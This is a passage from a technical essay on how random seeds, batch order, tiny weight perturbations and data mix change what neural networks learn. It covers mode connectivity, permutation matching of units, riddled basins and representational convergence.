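| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

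Batch order therefore changed individual predictions as much as new initial weights did. But the networks still got many of the same images wrong. Each was about 90% accurate, so if their mistakes were independent, two networks would disagree on at least 18% of images and both be wrong on only 1%. They disagreed on 10.7%, which means both were wrong on more than 4.5%.

### One bit is enough

The last row of the table is the most surprising. Summers and Dinneen changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. In one example, the changed network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.2 percentage points after one pass through the data and by 10.4 after three. Both networks eventually reached about 90% accuracy.

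Different sources of randomness have nearly equal effects because each changes some weight slightly and training amplifies the change. But after a one-bit change, a model with no hidden layer stayed very close to its original training path and gave identical test predictions. Its loss is convex, so it has no barrier on the straight line between any two parameter settings. Adding a single hidden layer made training unstable.

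In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how this sensitivity changes during training. They trained two copies of ResNet-20 with the same batch order and changed the weights of one copy at a chosen moment. At the start, changing a single weight was enough to create a barrier between the two copies by the end of training. The same changes made 0.5% of the way through training led to much smaller barriers. After the halfway point, only changes about a tenth as large as the initial weights still created a barrier.

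Training was more stable with a wider and shallower network, larger batches, or a longer initial period of small steps. Combining the wider network with the longer initial period helped further but did not remove the barriers. Weight decay and the Adam optimiser, both common choices, made training less stable.

Summers and Dinneen kept training identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and only then introduced randomness, yet the final accuracies varied almost as much as before. The similar network that Frankle and colleagues tested had become stable well before it was a tenth of the way through training. The two results are compatible, despite seeming to conflict about timing, because they measure different things. Early training can determine which linearly connected region a network ends in, while later randomness still determines where in the region it stops and which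 difficult images it gets right.

### Why greater precision may not help

Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, argue that when small changes to the initial weights alter the outcome, setting those weights more precisely barely helps. Their explanation involves basins, the sets of initial weights that lead to the same outcome. If two basins meet at an ordinary boundary, most starting points are safely inside one of them. But a basin can also be riddled, meaning that every point in it has points arbitrarily close by that lead to a different outcome.

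To measure this, Ly and Gong start two runs a distance of at most ε apart and record the probability f(ε) that they end differently. For small ε, this probability follows

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ.

If φ = 1, halving the distance between starting points halves the probability. In a network with two tanh units trained on eight examples with very large steps, the measured φ was 0.08, so halving the probability requires starting points almost 6,000 times closer together.

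Generic symmetry directly affects where training ends in this small network. The two most common outcomes are units with identical weights and units with exactly opposite weights. Training cannot leave either state once it reaches it, as with the mirrors in Ziyin's analysis. Ly and Gong found that training is chaotic near the identical-weight state and that some paths escape and end elsewhere. Dynamical systems theory predicts riddled basins under these conditions.

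Ly and Gong then looked for the same signs in about 500,000 larger networks. Their main example is a 12-layer classifier of handwritten digits, trained with half of the labels corrupted. Some units in its last hidden layer vanish during training, and 1,772 different sets of units vanished across a grid of 65,025 starting points. The measured φ was 0.000 ± 0.002, over distances spanning ten orders of magnitude. In 47.7% of cases, a one-bit change altered which units vanished, even on a processor that calculates identically in every run.

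That figure overstates how much the learned functions differ, because a network that loses its third unit and one that loses its seventh may be reordered copies of each other. The more relevant figure is the share of inputs on which pairs with nearly identical starting points disagreed. It was about 2.9% and did not decrease as the starting points moved closer together. The pattern also appeared without corrupted labels and with other architectures and optimisers. These results are evidence of riddled basins in deep networks but not a proof.

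Smaller training steps made both the weights and the predictions reproducible, but worsened performance in most of the configurations tested. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2026) similarly finds that in matrix factorisation, arbitrarily small changes to the initial weights can lead to very different outcomes near the largest step size at which training still converges. Training with smaller steps is stable.

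### Matching the units of two networks

Networks trained from different seeds can learn the same feature in different hidden units, so averaging their weights can combine unrelated units, as in the |x| example. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) tested how much of the barrier disappears if we first reorder one network's units to match the other's.

The number of possible orderings is enormous, about 10^55,109 for ResNet-50, so trying them all is impossible. Ainsworth and colleagues compared three ways to find a good one:

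- **Matching activations** pairs units that respond similarly to the training data.
- **Matching weights** pairs units so as to minimise the distance between the two networks' weights. The algorithm picks one layer, finds its best ordering while the other layers stay fixed, and repeats until nothing improves. It needs no data and usually takes seconds to minutes.
- **Learning the ordering** starts from the weight-matching result and uses training to lower the loss halfway between the networks. This gave the lowest barriers but required far more computing time.

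Reordering neurons removed the loss barrier between two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10. The networks had started from different weights and been trained on the data in different orders, but they lay in a single low-loss region once this symmetry was accounted for. On ImageNet, reordering lowered the barrier but did not eliminate it.

The result depends on training as well as on the architecture. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions that no reordering of neurons can connect linearly, so SGD must tend to find solutions that are easier to connect. Connectivity appears only gradually during training, and matching works poorly on untrained networks.

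Width matters too. According to *BUMP* (2026), the original method succeeded only for networks with layer normalisation that were 16 to 32 times wider than the standard version. Jordan and colleagues later extended the result to networks with batch normalisation or no normalisation.

Reordering units is not enough for transformers, because their attention heads also have the continuous query–key and value–output symmetries described earlier. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) allowed rotations, reflections and general invertible changes as well as permutations. They found the first straight paths with little or no barrier between two independently trained vision transformers, and between two independently trained GPT-2 language models.

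*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) tested larger vision transformers and Pythia models. Simple weight matching performed poorly. Learned matching reduced the barrier substantially but left a significant gap, and adjusting both networks at once reduced the barrier further. Leaving out the query–key or value–output symmetries raised the barrier, especially in vision transformers. For Pythia, the query–key symmetry made less difference.

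These results support the view that many apparent differences between networks come from generic symmetry. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) states that straight-line connections typically fail for the raw weights but often appear once researchers account for symmetries. A remaining barrier may reflect a real difference, or the search may have missed a better match.

Matching also leaves each network's predictions unchanged, because it only reorders units. If two networks disagree on 10.7% of images before matching, they disagree on the same images afterwards. Networks with zero barrier after matching lie in one region of low loss, but they may still have learned different things about some inputs.

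Kwok and colleagues applied weight matching to their pairs of networks that started out almost identical and then diverged, but it did not lower the barriers at all. They conclude that the networks came to differ in function and were not just reordered copies of one network. However, matching works best on wide networks, and theirs were of ordinary width. Stronger evidence for their conclusion is that the networks' internal responses to the same images also became less similar as the barriers grew, by a measure that ignores the order of the units.

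### Which features recur across many runs?

Training runs can disagree about individual images and still learn the same general method. Finding out whether they do requires many runs and a way to examine the networks' internals.

*PolyPythias* (2025) provides such runs for language models. It adds 45 training runs to the Pythia models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. It compares the runs' task performance, internal representations and weight changes during training, and concludes that language-model training is largely stable, with some exceptions. The runs use different data orders, so they can also be used to study how order affects what a model memorises.

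Stable averages can hide differences in particular circuits. For example, Wang and Murfet's small language models did not all form the same number of induction heads, even on unaltered data.

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied what makes training runs more or less alike. They use "solution degeneracy" to mean variation between separately trained networks, not flat directions in the loss around one of them. They trained 50 recurrent networks on each of four tasks, starting from different random weights. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step, feeding its internal state back into itself. The tasks were to remember the last signal on each channel, compare two pulses separated by a delay, generate a sine wave of a given frequency, and track a position from movements.

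They compared the networks at three levels. For behaviour, they measured how much the networks' errors varied on trials or delays twice as long as those in training. For dynamics, they compared how the networks' internal states changed over time, ignoring rotations and reflections. For weights, they measured the distance between the networks' recurrent weights after reordering the units to match as closely as possible.

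Making a task harder, for example by adding more channels to remember, made the networks' dynamics more similar and their behaviour more consistent, but their weights more different. Making the networks larger or regularising their structure made their dynamics, behaviour and weights more alike.

The first finding fits the idea that a demanding task rules out most ways of solving it. If so, the task determines what the runs share, while the seed causes much of the variation in weights. But the measure of weight distance accounts only for reordering of units. These networks use tanh units, so two networks that differ only by sign flips can look far apart. Some of the measured variation in weights may therefore come from another generic symmetry.

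### Do different networks converge on the same representation?

According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024, models' internal representations approach a shared statistical model of reality as the models become more capable, even if they have different architectures or learn from different kinds of data. If this is true, the structure that recurs across runs should increasingly reflect the world rather than the random seed.

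Convergence between models does not establish this by itself. Models trained on overlapping text or images, such as the Pythia models, may agree because their data has the same omissions and imbalances. A convincing test would need models trained on data from separate sources, with different omissions and imbalances.

The answer also depends on how researchers measure similarity. In the recurrent networks, the factors that made the dynamics more alike did not have the same effect on a standard measure of representational similarity. Kwok and colleagues point out that two networks can have similar representations without lying in the same low-loss region, because these measures ignore symmetries of the weights. So even if the networks' representations converged completely, their degeneracies might still differ.

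### The data mix is part of what the network models

Unlike random seed and batch order, the data mix can change which weights are optimal. Suppose a share p of the examples comes from a source where the right answer is x, and the rest comes from a source where it is 3x. The best weight for a model that predicts wx is then w = 3 − 2p, which gives w = 2 for an equal mix and w = 1.4 when 80% of the examples come from the first source.

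If the model can instead distinguish the sources and has a separate weight for each, as in the earlier example of prose and code, changing the proportions changes only the curvature, unless one source disappears, which lowers λ. Depending on what the model can represent, the data mix can change the solution, change only how precisely the data constrain it, or create an exact degeneracy.

Real datasets can differ in their proportions or in which examples they contain from the same source. The second difference sometimes has little effect. Frankle and colleagues cite an experiment by Nagarajan and Kolter, who trained networks from the same initial weights on non-overlapping subsets of a digit dataset. Test error stayed constant along the straight path between the trained networks' weights. Ainsworth and colleagues also matched and averaged networks trained on separate datasets. The merged network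 had a lower test loss than either original, though not a higher accuracy.

In small scientific datasets, the choice of training examples matters more. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained pairs of classifiers on nine chemistry benchmarks. Each classifier in a pair learned from a different bootstrap, a random sample drawn with repeats from the same training set. Within each pair, accuracies differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, but the classifiers disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test molecules.

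In these experiments, averaging several networks reduced the variation between seeds but not the variation between training samples. When Summers and Dinneen averaged the predictions of ten networks, disagreement fell from 10.7% between single networks to 2.9% between groups of ten. In the chemistry experiments, averaging networks trained on the same sample did not reduce the disagreement between samples, though two methods that change how the data are used did. The tasks differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But the contrast makes sense, because averaging over seeds cancels out differences that arise during training, while networks trained on the same sample all share the peculiarities of that sample.

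### Different cues for the same answer

A dataset can also contain several cues that give the right answer. If the cows in a collection of photographs always stand on grass, a classifier can recognise either the animal or the background. The two cues give different answers only if the data mix also includes cows away from grass or grass without cows.

Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied how such differences relate to straight paths in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023), probably drawing on that paper, states that if two models cannot be linearly connected, they are mechanistically dissimilar, which roughly means that they solve the task in different ways.

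The result has to allow for symmetry, because the two |x| networks have a barrier between them but differ only in the order of their units. The absence of a barrier also doesn't show that two networks use the same cue, since the two thermometer networks rely on different cues and have no barrier between them. A barrier on the straight path can therefore suggest that networks differ, but testing which cue they use requires inputs on which the cues disagree.

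Deliberately changing the data provides such tests and can also change what the network learns, as it did with the altered bracket datasets. With one of them, every model learned to count, whatever its seed or batch order. With the other, the models still differed, so the seed or the batch order affected the outcome.

The data can also change how sensitive training is to small disturbances. Kwok and colleagues found that networks trained first on the 100-class CIFAR-100 and then on the ten-class CIFAR-10 were more stable than networks trained in the opposite order. More training on the first dataset usually made image classifiers more stable, but this was not always true of language models. For two of the five language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the most initial training, out of three, had the largest barriers after further training.

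### Comparing LLCs across seeds and orders

Researchers have compared estimated LLCs across seeds mainly to check that a pattern recurs. Hoogland and colleagues did this for stages of training, and Cullen and colleagues did it for grokking. Their results suggest that the LLC follows a broadly similar course during training across seeds, but they do not show how much its final value varies.

The effect of batch order is less clear. In their bracket experiments, Wang and Murfet combined different seeds with different batch orders, which could have separated the two effects. However, they reported only the average accuracy of the resulting models and estimated LLCs for a different group of models.

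Such a comparison has to account for generic symmetry. Reordering units does not affect the estimated LLC if the sampling is perfect, but rescaling ReLU units can. Two seeds could therefore produce the same function with different estimated LLCs only because training balanced the incoming and outgoing weights differently.

A useful experiment would be to train a network with every combination of several initial weights and several batch orders on the same data, then estimate the degeneracy of each trained network at different precisions. This would show whether the estimates vary mainly with the initial weights or mainly with the batch order. Repeating the experiment on fresh samples and on different data mixes would show how large those differences are compared with the effect of the data.
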